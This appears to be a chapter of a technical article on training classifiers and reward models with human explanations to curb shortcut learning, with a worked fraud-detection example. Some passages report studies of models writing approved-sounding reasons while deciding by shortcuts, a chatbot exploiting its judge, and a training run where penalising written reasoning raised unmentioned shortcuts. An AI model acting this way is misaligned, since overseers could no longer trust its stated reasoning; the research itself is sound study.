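The most direct test of whether written reasons protect a classifier against shortcuts is *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (Ludan, Meng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, on four tasks with human explanations. Fine-tuning means further training a model that has already learned from general text. They trained one version to write only the label and the other to write the explanation and then the label.

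To plant a cue, the researchers selected 1,000 training examples so that all 500 with one label had the cue and all 500 with the other lacked it. When the cue was length, for example, every offensive post was long and every inoffensive post was short. The other cues were whether the first verb was in the present tense, whether the first noun was plural, and which of two groups software had sorted the text into. People would find the last cue hard to notice. The 500 test examples came from the original data, without the planted correlation. The table gives the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four cues.

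| Task | Labels only, no cue | Labels only, cue planted | With reasons, no cue | With reasons, cue planted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this claim true? | 84.2 | 69.1 | 85.0 | 79.1 |
| Does one sentence imply the other? (e-SNLI) | 91.6 | 71.4 | 89.2 | 84.4 |
| Which sentence makes more sense? | 97.0 | 91.9 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| Is this post offensive? | 79.0 | 67.9 | 75.0 | 70.4 |

On the sentence pairs, the cue lowered the labels-only model's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, but lowered the accuracy of the model trained with reasons by only 5. Training with reasons also reduced the correlation between the model's predictions and the cue from 0.49 to 0.18, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. This is strong evidence because it comes from decisions on examples where the cue no longer works. Nobody had to identify the cue, whereas a penalty on marked features works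 only if someone knows which features to mark.

Reasons helped most where the labels-only model had come to depend heavily on the cue. When length was the cue for offensive posts, reasons raised accuracy only from 50.4% to 53.4%, and guessing would have given 50%. On the task of choosing the more sensible sentence, reasons didn't improve accuracy on average, apparently because GPT-3 hardly picked up the cues there.

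The cue also had to be very reliable for reasons to help. In tests on the sentence pairs, they helped only once the correlation between cue and label exceeded about 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that real data may instead contain several weaker cues, which they did not test. A developer who adds reasons to data with no strong shortcut may lose a little accuracy, as happened on three of the four tasks.

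Reasons helped larger models more when a cue was present and hurt them less when it was absent. With a cue, reasons raised average accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for the smallest GPT-3 model, which has 2.7 billion parameters, and by 6.9 for the largest, which has 175 billion. Without a cue, they lowered it by 13.2 points for the smallest and 1.8 for the largest. A 13-billion-parameter version achieved 95% of the largest model's gain. In two much smaller models, T5 and BART, reasons weakened the link between predictions and the cue without raising accuracy. Ludan and colleagues suggest that small models have difficulty writing good explanations.

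### How much depends on what the reasons say

A model can improve after training on reasons without having learned from their content. To check for this, Ludan and colleagues gave each training example a reason written for a different example with the same label. On the claims and the sentence pairs, these irrelevant reasons raised accuracy by 2.85 percentage points over labels alone, while the proper reasons raised it by 10.25. Roughly a quarter of the gain therefore did not require a relevant reason. The researchers speculate that having to write any explanation distracts the model from the cue.

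Their average correlations for this experiment can mislead because positive and negative values cancel out. On the claims, the average correlation between predictions and cue was 0.12 with the irrelevant reasons and 0.25 with the proper ones, which makes the irrelevant reasons appear to work better. But the 0.12 is an average of 0.46 for one cue, 0.32 for another and −0.43 for a third, and a model with a correlation of −0.43 is still following the cue, in the opposite direction.

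Given 10 human explanations and the correct labels, GPT-3 wrote explanations for the rest of the training set. Training on these explanations raised accuracy by 8.3 points on the claims and 10.1 points on the sentence pairs, while training on human explanations raised it by 10.0 and 13.1 points. Both tasks mostly need general knowledge, so the result may not carry over to explanations that depend on knowledge specific to a particular hospital or bank.

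Later researchers have often used a large "teacher" model to write reasons for a small "student" model, a practice called distillation. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace found in 2024 that students improved even when the reasons came after the label and were incoherent or incomplete, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025). A reason written after the label cannot directly influence it, and a student can learn little from an incoherent one. As with the swapped reasons, some of the benefit probably came from another effect of training on extra text.

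Xie and colleagues tried to make the content count by separating correct reasons from erroneous ones. Their teacher, a version of ChatGPT, wrote one of each for every question. They treated a reason as correct if it ended in the right answer. The student then learned two tasks:

1. Given the question, write the correct reason, then the phrase "the rationale is right", then the answer.
2. Given the question, an erroneous reason and the phrase "the rationale is wrong", write the correct reason.

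A right answer can follow from a bad argument, so the researchers also gave each example for the first task a weight, proportional to

exp(−(L_r + L_a + |L_r − L_a|) / τ)

L_r is the loss on the words of the reason, L_a is the loss on the answer, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. The sum in brackets equals twice the larger loss, so an example counts for less if either its reason or its answer is hard to predict. With τ at 5, the best value they tried, an example with losses of 1 and 1 gets about three times the weight of one with losses of 1 and 4. This weighting reduces the influence of reasons that do not support their answers. It could also make training worse where there is a shortcut, because the few training examples that contradict the shortcut are likely to have high answer losses too, and so would count for less.

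The method improved accuracy most on the kinds of question used in training. With LLaMA2-7B as the student, accuracy on held-out questions from the training tasks was 69.8%, compared with 60.2% for the strongest earlier method and 58.5% for ordinary distillation. On four out-of-domain tests, the method averaged 48.7%, compared with 47.3% for the earlier method. With Mistral-7B as the student, the earlier method did better on those four tests, averaging 59.4% to the new method's 57.7%. None of the tests contained a known shortcut, so higher accuracy is only indirect evidence that the student relied less on shortcuts.

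### Explained examples in a prompt

A developer who cannot retrain a model can put explained examples in its prompt. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models on six tasks. Each prompt with examples contained six of a kind the model had answered wrongly without help. Some prompts gave only the correct answers, and others added reasons written by people, the model itself or another language model. Human reasons were available for only two of the tasks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The "step by step" column shows results for a prompt that contained no examples and just told the model to reason before answering.

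| Task | Step by step | Answers only | Human reasons | GPT-4o-mini's reasons | o3-mini's reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday knowledge | 75.6 | 79.1 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 59.1 | 72.4 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
| Spotting sarcasm | 75.2 | 58.7 | none | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| True-or-false logic | 80.6 | 67.1 | none | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Judging causes | 64.8 | 61.9 | none | 65.0 | 65.4 |
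| School mathematics | 80.9 | 72.4 | none | 76.8 | 76.5 |

Human reasons made almost no difference on the sentence pairs and slightly lowered accuracy on everyday knowledge. Accuracy rose a lot on sarcasm and logic, with reasons written by other models. But much of that gain also appeared when the model had no examples and reasoned step by step. The explained examples may therefore have helped partly by getting the model to write out its reasoning before it answered. On mathematics, the plain instruction worked better than any of the explained examples in the table.

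The content of the reasons mattered. When Dhaini and colleagues replaced each human reason with one written for another example, accuracy fell by 10.6 percentage points on the sentence pairs but did not fall on everyday knowledge. Mismatched reasons from GPT-4o-mini lowered accuracy by an average of 10.2 points over the six tasks. A developer who puts reviewers' notes into prompts could therefore lose more accuracy by attaching the wrong note than they would gain from the right one, judging by the gains on the two tasks with human reasons. The study measured ordinary accuracy, so it does not show whether explained examples keep a model from relying on shortcuts.

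### Judges trained on people's reasons

Many chatbot developers collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and train a judge, also called a reward model, to predict them. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the judge rates highly. The judge is a classifier whose label is the better answer, and it can learn shortcuts, such as favouring long or neatly formatted answers, which the chatbot may then learn to exploit. Many recent judges write reasons before their verdict, so developers can compare those reasons with people's.

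*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a user who froze during a presentation. A judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer to the clinical one, but gives the sympathetic answer's bullet points as the reason. A test that scored only verdicts would count this as a success.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often judges give the same reasons as people. They started with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert annotators explained their preferences, and used a language model to split each explanation into separate points. Another language model matched these with the points in the judge's explanation, using each point at most once. The score is the share of human points that the judge also made.

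In one case, a user wanted advertisements of under 100 characters for a product called "Tips". The annotator preferred answer B and made four points, including that answer A exceeded the limit and never named the product. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3 made three of the four points. o3-mini made none of them and praised B's emoji and its heading, which merely claimed that B met the limit. Across the dataset, the two models chose the preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's score for its reasons was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested made only about 40% of the annotators' points.

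Wang and colleagues then trained judges on the human points as well as the preferences. The reward for each judgement was

reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × average precision of the reasons

Average precision is higher when the matching reasons come early in the judge's list. Suppose the annotator made four points and the judge gives five reasons, of which the first, second and fourth match. The precision at each match is the share of reasons so far that match, which gives 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. Average precision is the sum of these divided by the annotator's four points, or 0.69. If the same three reasons came last, it would be 0.36. The score is zero if the judge's verdict is wrong, even if its reasons are good.

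The researchers compared this with training on verdicts alone, starting from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For the larger of two judges, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench, which tests subtle differences and biases towards style, and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, which tests harder reasoning. Training a chatbot with this judge also raised the chatbot's creative writing score from 62.0% to 69.1%. Its score on difficult general requests rose from 19.1% to 21.2%, but the two confidence intervals overlapped.

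Training the judge on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. The share of people's points that it recovered fell from 25% to 21%, while training on both verdicts and people's reasons raised it to 37%. One-sided praise, which commends one answer without comparing it to the other, rose from 18% of the judge's reasons to 62% with verdict-only training, but almost disappeared when the reward included people's reasons. On creative-writing examples explained by different annotators, the judge trained on both recovered 25% of the points, hardly more than the 24% before training. Its improvement at giving people's reasons was therefore mostly limited to the kind of data it was trained on.

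Lai and colleagues found the same divergence with a stricter measure, the share of correct verdicts whose stated reason missed the decisive point. The table shows the results on HelpSteer3.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with the wrong reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% |

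Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons for this study. For HelpSteer3 it combined the human reviewers' comments, but for most of the other training data it had only the label, so the judges learned largely from reasons written by a model. Gemini also graded the test, which makes its own score of 5.6% on the measure in the last column hard to compare with the others. Neither study's numbers are plain error rates, because two people can prefer the same answer for different good reasons. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that strict matching could penalise a valid alternative.

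Even so, how often a judge gave the wrong reason was a useful sign of how well it would train a chatbot. RRM-32B, an existing judge, matched Qwen3-14B's accuracy but gave the wrong reason for 59% of its correct verdicts. A chatbot trained with RRM-32B got steadily higher ratings from the judge while its performance on independent tests collapsed. Across the judges that the team compared, the resulting chatbot's performance had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of judgements that had both the right verdict and the right reason, but 0.37 with verdict accuracy alone. The set of judges was small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

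Human-written reasons are expensive, and in *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) train a judge without reference explanations. Their method samples several judgements with the same correct verdict, checks whether each reason is valid and supports the verdict, and trains the judge to prefer judgements with better reasons. The trained judge outperformed strong existing judges.

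### Writing the approved reason without using it

All of these methods except prompting train a model to produce text that resembles a good reason. A model can learn to do that and still choose the label in some other way. In the label-first arrangement, it necessarily does. In the reason-first arrangement, the moderation model could write "It would take the vote from people because of their religion" and then write "remove" because the comment contains "Muslims". Both the reason and the label match the moderator's, so training would have nothing to correct. (Networks can get round a penalty on attention weights in a similar way.)

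In some of the experiments, models did this or something close to it. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge for its reasons alone, its verdicts contradicted those reasons. Multiplying the reward for the reasons by the reward for the verdict removes the incentive for such contradictions, but a judge can still pick a winner by a shortcut and then list the points that people usually make. In the distillation study, language models rated whether each reason a student model gave supported its answer. Even after Xie and colleagues' training, about 19% of the reasons did not. The rest were consistent with the answers, but this does not establish that the reasons produced them.

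Testing whether a model uses its stated reason is difficult. Dhaini and colleagues tried two automated tests. The first rewrites the reason to support a different answer, gives it back to the model, and checks whether the model changes its answer to match. This shows that the model can follow a reason it is given, but its original answer may still have come from something else. The second test combines three different checks, and the two tests disagreed on about half of the explanations. Ludan and colleagues avoid the difficulty by ignoring what the model wrote and measuring its decisions when the cue no longer predicts the correct answer.

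Training pressure on a model's written reasoning can also hide a problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. (Shortcuts here are ways around the intended task, not misleading features of the data.) Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Nobody gave the model human rationales to imitate, but training on them carries a related risk, because it also changes what a model writes about its decisions, and the decisions may not change to match. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

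## Worked example: a fraud classifier that flags rapid payments

In fraud detection, velocity is the number of payments or attempted payments within a short period. High velocity often accompanies fraud, but honest customers sometimes make several payments in quick succession. A classifier that treats high velocity as proof of fraud will therefore block some honest customers. A reviewer who knows the customer can explain why a particular payment was harmless.

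### Why speed accompanies fraud

A velocity check counts how often the same card, device or internet address appears within a set time, and flags or blocks payments when the count exceeds a limit. According to *Payment fraud detection*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, these checks are among the most common fraud rules.

Rules that flag rapid payments work largely because of card testing. Criminals who buy stolen card numbers don't know which ones still work, so they run a script that tries many of them at a real shop, usually for a tiny amount or nothing. They then use or sell the cards that pass. J.P. Morgan's guide *What is card testing?* describes the signs: a sudden rise in the number of different cards per minute, many declined payments, and repeated attempts that change only one detail, such as the security code. The payments come quickly because a script makes them, but the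 stronger evidence of theft is that one person or device is trying many cards.

Legitimate payments also come in bursts. A customer may buy ten presents in an evening, or a shop's software may retry failed subscription payments. Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* warns that extreme spikes in these retries can look like an attack. A limit that suits the average payment may also be too strict for repeat customers who spend a lot and too lenient for new ones, so Stripe recommends rules that take the customer's history into account. J.P. Morgan notes that card testing may increase during holidays and promotions, when heavy legitimate traffic helps hide it.

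### Two rules that fit the same labels

This constructed example uses round numbers. A shop has 1,000 labelled payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its classifier receives two yes-or-no inputs for each payment: whether it was rapid, and whether the same device had tried several cards. Ten of the fraud records have no card count, and the software treats a missing count as "no".

| Kind of payment | Rapid | Several cards on record | Training data | Holiday season |
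| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud, cards counted | Yes | Yes | 90 | 90 |
| Fraud, card count missing | Yes | No | 10 | 10 |
| Honest, one card, in a burst | Yes | No | 10 | 300 |
| Honest, one card, at normal speed | No | No | 890 | 600 |

A "speed rule" that flags every rapid payment catches all 100 frauds in the training data but also flags 10 honest payments. A "card rule" that flags every payment with several cards on record flags no honest payments but misses 10 frauds. Each makes 10 errors, so both are 99% accurate. Their F1 scores are also close, at 0.952 for the speed rule and 0.947 for the card rule.

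A trained classifier can estimate the probability of fraud instead of following either rule. Logistic regression, with a constant and a weight for each input, can match the share of fraud in each combination of inputs. The two rules disagree only about the 20 payments that are rapid but have no record of several cards. Half of these are fraudulent, so the classifier gives each a fraud probability of about 0.5. Whether it blocks them depends on details such as the strength of weight decay or the shop's blocking threshold. A shop that fears fraud more than lost sales might set the threshold at 0.4 and block all 20, as the speed rule would.

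In the holiday season, 300 of the 900 honest payments are rapid. The speed rule flags them all, so its accuracy falls to 70% and its precision to 25%. The card rule still makes 10 errors and remains 99% accurate. Real fraud is usually much rarer than in this example, which lowers the speed rule's precision further. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent and a third of honest payments were rapid, the rule would flag 333 honest payments for every fraudulent one.

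### Applying one reviewer's note in three ways

During the season, a reviewer releases a blocked payment and writes, "Rapid, but one long-held card, sent to the home address." If the shop uses only the corrected label, it adds one honest payment to the 20 ambiguous ones. The share of fraud among them falls from 10 in 20 (0.50) to 10 in 21 (0.48), so the label barely reduces the ambiguity.

The shop could instead turn the note into a labelling function. The function labels a payment as honest if it is rapid, uses only one card, comes from a customer who has used that card for at least a year, and goes to the customer's home address. Otherwise it abstains. The reviewer wrote only "long-held", so the one-year limit is the developer's guess. Suppose the function finds 200 such payments among the shop's unlabelled records. On the enlarged training set of 1,200, the speed rule makes 210 errors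 and the card rule still makes 10, so the card rule is now clearly more accurate, at 99.2% compared with 82.5%. The share of fraud in the ambiguous group drops to 10 in 220, or about 0.05.

This result depends on the 200 payments being honest. A thief who takes over an account also takes over its history. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes a language-model system, tested on payments from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, whose instructions warn that a hijacked account can have a deceptively consistent history. The home-address condition gives some protection, since a thief usually wants the goods sent elsewhere. A reviewer should still check a sample, although if 10 of the 200 were fraudulent, a random sample of 50 would have about a 5% chance of missing them all.

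The second option is to make counterexamples that vary the speed and keep the context fixed. CAIPI, the method that adds edited copies with their original labels, would start from the payment the reviewer released. If the customer had made 12 payments in an hour, the software could make copies with one, four and eight, all with the same card and address and all labelled honest. The slow copies would change the classifier little, because it already accepts slow payments with one card. It is more useful to start from honest payments at normal speed, again with one long-held card and the home address, and make them rapid. Adding 200 of these copies would change the two rules' accuracy exactly as the labelling function did.

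No customer made the payments in the edited copies, so the reviewer must be confident that the label would still be right after the edit. Twelve payments in an hour may be gift shopping, but 500 would suggest a script. Each copy must also be consistent. A record with 12 payments in the past hour and three days since the last payment is impossible, and a classifier may learn a pattern from it that doesn't occur in real payments.

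The third option is the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. Suppose the classifier is a logistic regression that has come to rely on speed, with a constant of −1.8, a weight of 4 for "rapid" and a weight of 0.5 for "several cards". The released payment has a total of 2.2, which gives it a fraud probability p of 0.90. If the developer marks speed as irrelevant for this payment, the penalty is

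(weight of "rapid" × (1 − 2p))²

which is (4 × −0.8)², or 10.24. With a weight of 0.5 and the same probability, it would be only 0.16. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by lowering the weight, and raise the weight of "several cards" to keep catching card testers. The table shows the fraud probabilities if the two weights change places.

| Payment | "Rapid" 4, "several cards" 0.5 | "Rapid" 0.5, "several cards" 4 |
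| --- | --- | --- |
| Rapid, one card | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Rapid, several cards | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Normal speed, several cards | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Normal speed, one card | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The new weights release the reviewer's customer and also catch a card tester who works slowly.

The penalty works here because the classifier was confidently wrong. But a logistic regression trained on the original labels gives this kind of payment a probability close to 0.5, where the penalty is almost zero whatever the weight of "rapid". The labelling function and the counterexamples don't have this weakness.

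### Where the correction can go wrong

The reviewer meant only that speed was harmless for this customer. If the developer marks speed as irrelevant for every payment, the classifier loses the only recorded sign of the ten frauds with missing card counts. Marking speed as irrelevant only for payments like the one reviewed doesn't solve this in a logistic regression, which has a single weight for speed, so lowering it for one customer lowers it for everyone.

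One remedy is to add an input that combines speed with context. It is "yes" if a payment is rapid and the records do not confirm one long-held card and a home address. For the reviewer's customer this input is "no", so a penalty on that payment lowers the general weight of speed but does not change the weight of the combined input. If every honest burst in the example meets the reviewer's conditions, and the software stops treating a missing card count as a single card, a classifier that flags payments only when the combined input is "yes" would make no errors in the training data or the holiday season. It would be better than both the speed rule and the card rule because it uses speed as the reviewer does.

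Training can also shift weight from the penalised speed feature to another one. Real systems often have several, and the velocity summary in SR-Fraud, for instance, includes the shortest and median gaps between payments and counts for the last 10 and 30 minutes. Suppose the shop's classifier also receives "less than five minutes since the last payment". Training could cut the weight of "rapid" from 4 to 0.5 and give the new input a weight of 3.5. The reviewer's payment would still have a total of 2.2 and a fraud probability of 0.90, so the classifier would still block it. But the penalty would have fallen from 10.24 to 0.16, as if the correction had worked. To prevent this, the developer has to mark all the speed features together, including less obvious ones such as the amount spent in the past hour.

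Finally, a classifier can't learn from context that nobody recorded. If the data contain neither the age of the card nor the delivery address, the reviewer's payment has the same inputs as the ten frauds with missing card counts. Any classifier that uses only those inputs must give the same answer to all of them, so it will make at least 10 errors on the 20 ambiguous payments in the training data, however the developer trains it. The note is then most useful as a reason to record more information.

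### Testing whether speed still changes the decision

Because another speed feature can replace the penalised one, a developer should test the classifier's decisions directly:

1. Choose honest payments, held back from training, that each have one long-held card and a home address.
2. Copy each payment and change every speed feature together, using values from real bursts and real periods of normal buying. Leave everything else unchanged.
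3. Run the classifier on each original and its copy, and count how often the decision differs.

The speed rule would change its decision on all 900 honest holiday payments, while the card rule would change its decision on none of them. Changing all the speed features at once is essential. In the classifier with two of them, changing only "rapid" raises the fraud probability of a payment at normal speed from 0.14 to 0.21, which changes no decisions and makes the classifier appear to be fixed. Changing both raises the probability to 0.90.

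A classifier that ignored speed completely would also pass this test. The developer therefore needs a second group of payments for which reviewers want speed to matter, such as those with no card count. In this group, the decisions should still change.

### Analysts' reasons in real fraud systems

No public study seems to measure how much a fraud classifier relies on velocity before and after training on a reviewer's explanation. Evidence about fraud systems is scarce in general, partly because companies can't easily publish details without helping criminals. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 18 sources on language models in fraud work and found that most report only offline accuracy, retrieval gains or case studies. The available studies do show how companies collect analysts' reasons and how well models learn to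 predict them.

One of the earliest examples is Fraud Sciences, which PayPal bought in 2008. According to *Machine Learning and Fraud Modeling*, a chapter of an O'Reilly handbook on fraud prevention, an analyst who investigated a fraudulent payment had to suggest a new feature for the model, or at least select the main reasons for the decision from a list. The company then turned those reasons into features. This addresses unrecorded context, because when an analyst keeps writing "long-held card", the engineers learn that they should record the card's age. The classifier still has to learn from labels how to use the new feature.

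Recorded context can be very valuable even without analysts' reasons. In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017), Wedge, Kanter and colleagues used software to generate more than 200 features for payments at BBVA, a Spanish bank. Many summarised the card's past use, such as its average payment or usual time of day. On 1.85 million new payments, their model produced 54% fewer false alarms than the bank's existing system. Some of that improvement may have come from other differences between the two systems.

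The closest published match to a reviewer ticking reasons is JOEL, a neural network from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, described in *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020). JOEL first scores a payment on a fixed list of patterns, and a final layer then uses those scores to predict fraud. An analyst sees the prediction and the patterns, decides whether to accept the payment, and ticks the patterns that justified the decision. Training adds a cross-entropy loss for the patterns to the usual loss for the fraud label.

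The list includes "High speed ordering", "Good customer history" and "All details match", so an analyst can record most of the note in the constructed example by ticking all three and accepting the payment. The final layer could then learn that a good history offsets speed.

The researchers had 9.3 million payments from an online retailer but no ticked patterns, so they first made approximate labels from the retailer's existing fraud rules. They used a specialist-checked list of 300 links between rules and patterns. For example, a rule for customers who had tried a certain number of different cards in the past week was linked to "Suspicious Customer" and "Suspicious Payment". After the network had trained on these labels, three analysts gave it feedback. They reviewed 1,561 payments, and the researchers kept 561 of these for testing. The table gives the AUC for several patterns. An AUC of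 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Pattern | Tested on labels made from rules | Tested on analysts' ticks, before feedback | Tested on analysts' ticks, after feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High speed ordering | 0.947 | 0.737 | 0.687 |
| Good customer history | 0.837 | 0.425 | 0.327 |
| All details match | 0.647 | 0.350 | 0.398 |
| Suspicious items | 0.850 | 0.291 | 0.712 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.845 | 0.539 | 0.613 |

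Feedback improved the network's average performance, but not on the patterns that matter most in the velocity example. The network became worse at recognising high-speed ordering. It was already worse than guessing at recognising good customer history, and feedback made it worse still, so it tended to give higher scores to payments on which analysts had not ticked that pattern. The old rules probably caused the poor start, because the retailer had written them to detect suspicious behaviour and few described honest customers. Balayan and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have understood the patterns differently, which could explain the decline after feedback. The analysts were also only 60% to 64% accurate at the main task in a small check.

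These figures measure how well the network predicts analysts' reasons, not whether it uses them properly. Balayan and colleagues acknowledge that a network can predict patterns without using their meaning in its decisions. Each pattern score is a decimal number, so training can also hide other information in it. For example, a slightly higher score for "Suspicious Payment" might actually indicate rapid payments.

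Feedzai's next study, *Weakly Supervised Multi-Task Learning for Concept-Based Explainability* (Belém, Balayan and colleagues, 2021), looked for better ways to combine the two kinds of label. The most successful method trained a network on 4.8 million payments with rule-made reasons, then adjusted it using payments that analysts had labelled. Compared with training on analysts' labels alone, this improved the prediction of reasons by 9.26% and fraud detection by 417.8%. The gain in fraud detection is weak evidence for the value of reasons, because the comparison network had only 842 training payments. A network trained on millions of fraud labels would probably detect much more fraud even without reasons.

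*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024), also from Feedzai, provides a fairer comparison. On difficult payments from an online retailer, an ordinary neural network caught 63.4% of fraud while wrongly flagging 5% of honest payments. A network that had to make its decision through the listed patterns caught only 47.5% at the same false alarm rate. The list probably left out information that the ordinary network found useful, whether real evidence or shortcuts. *DiConStruct* therefore leaves the original classifier unchanged and trains a second model to explain its scores. This keeps the accuracy, but the explanations no longer correct the classifier, and Moreira and colleagues note that the second model tends to copy any shortcuts in the first.

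Some feedback systems collect no reasons. Kadam (2024), in *Enhancing Financial Fraud Detection with Human-in-the-Loop Feedback and Feedback Propagation*, had experts at the fraud-prevention company Vesta score 3,457 payments from 0 to 100 for how fraudulent they looked. Software then spread the scores to payments that shared details such as a phone number. For example, a score of 100 would add 40 points to a linked payment with a similarity of 0.8 and a link of half the maximum strength. On average across many models, the experts' scores raised AUC by 7.24%, and spreading them raised it by a further 2.19%. Models that treated each payment separately gained least. These figures should be treated with caution because some models had an AUC well below 0.5 even with feedback, so reversing their predictions would have improved them.

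This method would not help much with the holiday customer. A score of zero has no effect on other payments, so clearing one legitimate burst doesn't reduce suspicion of similar ones. The experts' scores also don't show whether they based their judgement on the speed, the number of cards or the address.

### Reasons and outcomes in language-model systems

In language-model systems, analysts can give their reasons as ordinary sentences. *SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Chinese online retailer JD.com that addresses an error very like the velocity shortcut. A general-purpose model labelled a buyer a scalper, someone who buys goods to resell at a profit, because 80 orders were going to several provinces. The expert responded that high frequency "cannot be judged in isolation", because the customer could be a company buying supplies or someone sending gifts. In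 another case the model classified 20 restaurant orders from one internet address as an attack, although people in the same office or on the same campus often order together.

SHERLOCK uses such explanations in two ways. It stores innocent reasons for suspicious patterns in an expert-checked database and retrieves the relevant ones when a similar case arrives. It also trains the model on examples that first list possible risks and then rule out the mistaken ones. A further stage of training teaches the model to prefer these expert-checked analyses to its own first attempts. When JD.com used the system, experts accepted 82% of its analyses. That is encouraging, but experts can accept an analysis without knowing how much the order count influenced it.

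Other systems learn mainly from results. *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2026) has a model list signs of risk and signs of trust before it decides, and trains it with rewards. The instructions leave the model to work out which signs are valid, so it would need to see a burst of legitimate payments during training to learn what the reviewer could have explained.

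SR-Fraud learns from outcomes such as chargebacks (payments disputed by customers). A language model receives a payment, up to 15 of the customer's earlier payments and the velocity summary, and gives a risk level from 1 to 5. Levels 4 and 5 mean "block". Once a week, a language model analyzes past errors to identify where new rules might help. A program then builds candidate rules and tests them on past payments. It accepts a new blocking rule only if a cautious estimate of the rule's precision is more than 1.15 times the original system's. Accepted rules can change only borderline decisions, by blocking a payment at level 3 or releasing one at level 4.

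Tan and colleagues also tested a version without the checking step, in which the language model wrote general lessons from its errors and added them directly to the next week's instructions. With three language models, this version blocked between 14.8% and 41.4% of payments, while SR-Fraud blocked between 4.6% and 6.4%. A shop that adds reviewers' notes to a model's instructions without testing them could have a similar problem, because a note that is right about one customer may be far too broad as a general lesson.

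Another experiment tested whether the model used the customer's history. For customers with at least three earlier payments, the model blocked 4.5% of payments when given the correct history, 1.9% when given none, and 60.6% when given another customer's. The payments were identical, so the decisions depended on context. However, swapping the history also replaced the velocity summary, so the experiment can't separate the effect of speed from that of the customer's other habits.

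SR-Fraud's advantage over a conventional model was uncertain. Tan and colleagues compared it with CatBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees, and had both block the same number of payments. SR-Fraud's F1 was 7.5 percentage points higher than that of a CatBoost model trained once, but only 3.3 points higher than that of one retrained every month, and the 3.3-point difference was not statistically significant.

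Reviewers' reasons could also help fill a gap in learning from outcomes. If the system wrongly blocks a customer who is buying gifts quickly, the payment never goes through, so no later record shows that it was honest. Tan and colleagues therefore have to estimate how many blocked payments were honest from similar payments that scored just below the blocking threshold. A reviewer who releases the customer's payment and explains why provides direct evidence that it was honest, which chargebacks can't provide.

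## Published corrections: identity words, skin patches and plant backgrounds

Researchers have corrected shortcuts in classifiers for hate speech, skin cancer and plant disease, then tested the classifiers on data where the shortcut was absent or misleading. In the main studies, people stated a general rule that software applied to each example, rather than explaining the examples one by one.

### Names of social groups in hate speech

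Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, studied classifiers that give too much weight to the names of social groups. They trained BERT on 24,353 posts from the social network Gab, about 8% of them labelled hateful. The model flagged a racist post containing the word "blacks", but also a New York Times sentence that described ethnic hatred as "black against black".

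To find the words responsible, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the same posts. From the words with the largest weights, they picked 25 that identify groups, including "muslim", "women" and "black". An attribution method showed that several of these were also among the most important words for BERT. Their rule was that a listed word should not count as evidence of hate by itself, but may count in combination with the words around it.

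They turned this rule into an explanation loss using an attribution method called sampling and occlusion. To score a word w, the software replaces its neighbours with plausible words from a language model, then blanks out w and records how far the score for "hateful" drops. It repeats this with other neighbours and averages the drops to get φ(w). Training minimises

label loss + α × (sum of φ(w)² over the listed words in the post)

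Suppose blanking out "Muslims" lowers the score by 3 in the original comment, but by 1, 0.5 and 0 with three sets of replacement neighbours. Then φ is 0.5, and the penalty is 0.25 × α. Training pushes the 0.5 towards zero without directly penalising the drop of 3, so the classifier can still use what the word means in that comment.

The test used 12,500 New York Times articles that contain the listed words. The researchers assumed that these articles contain no hate speech outside quotations, so nearly every flagged article is a false positive. They compared the penalty with deleting the 25 words from all training and test texts. The figures are percentages averaged over ten runs.

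| Training method | News articles wrongly flagged | Recall on Gab posts | F1 on Gab posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 22.2 | 66.8 | 67.9 |
| Listed words deleted | 10.2 | 60.1 | 63.4 |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 16.8 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 9.9 | 69.4 | 66.7 |

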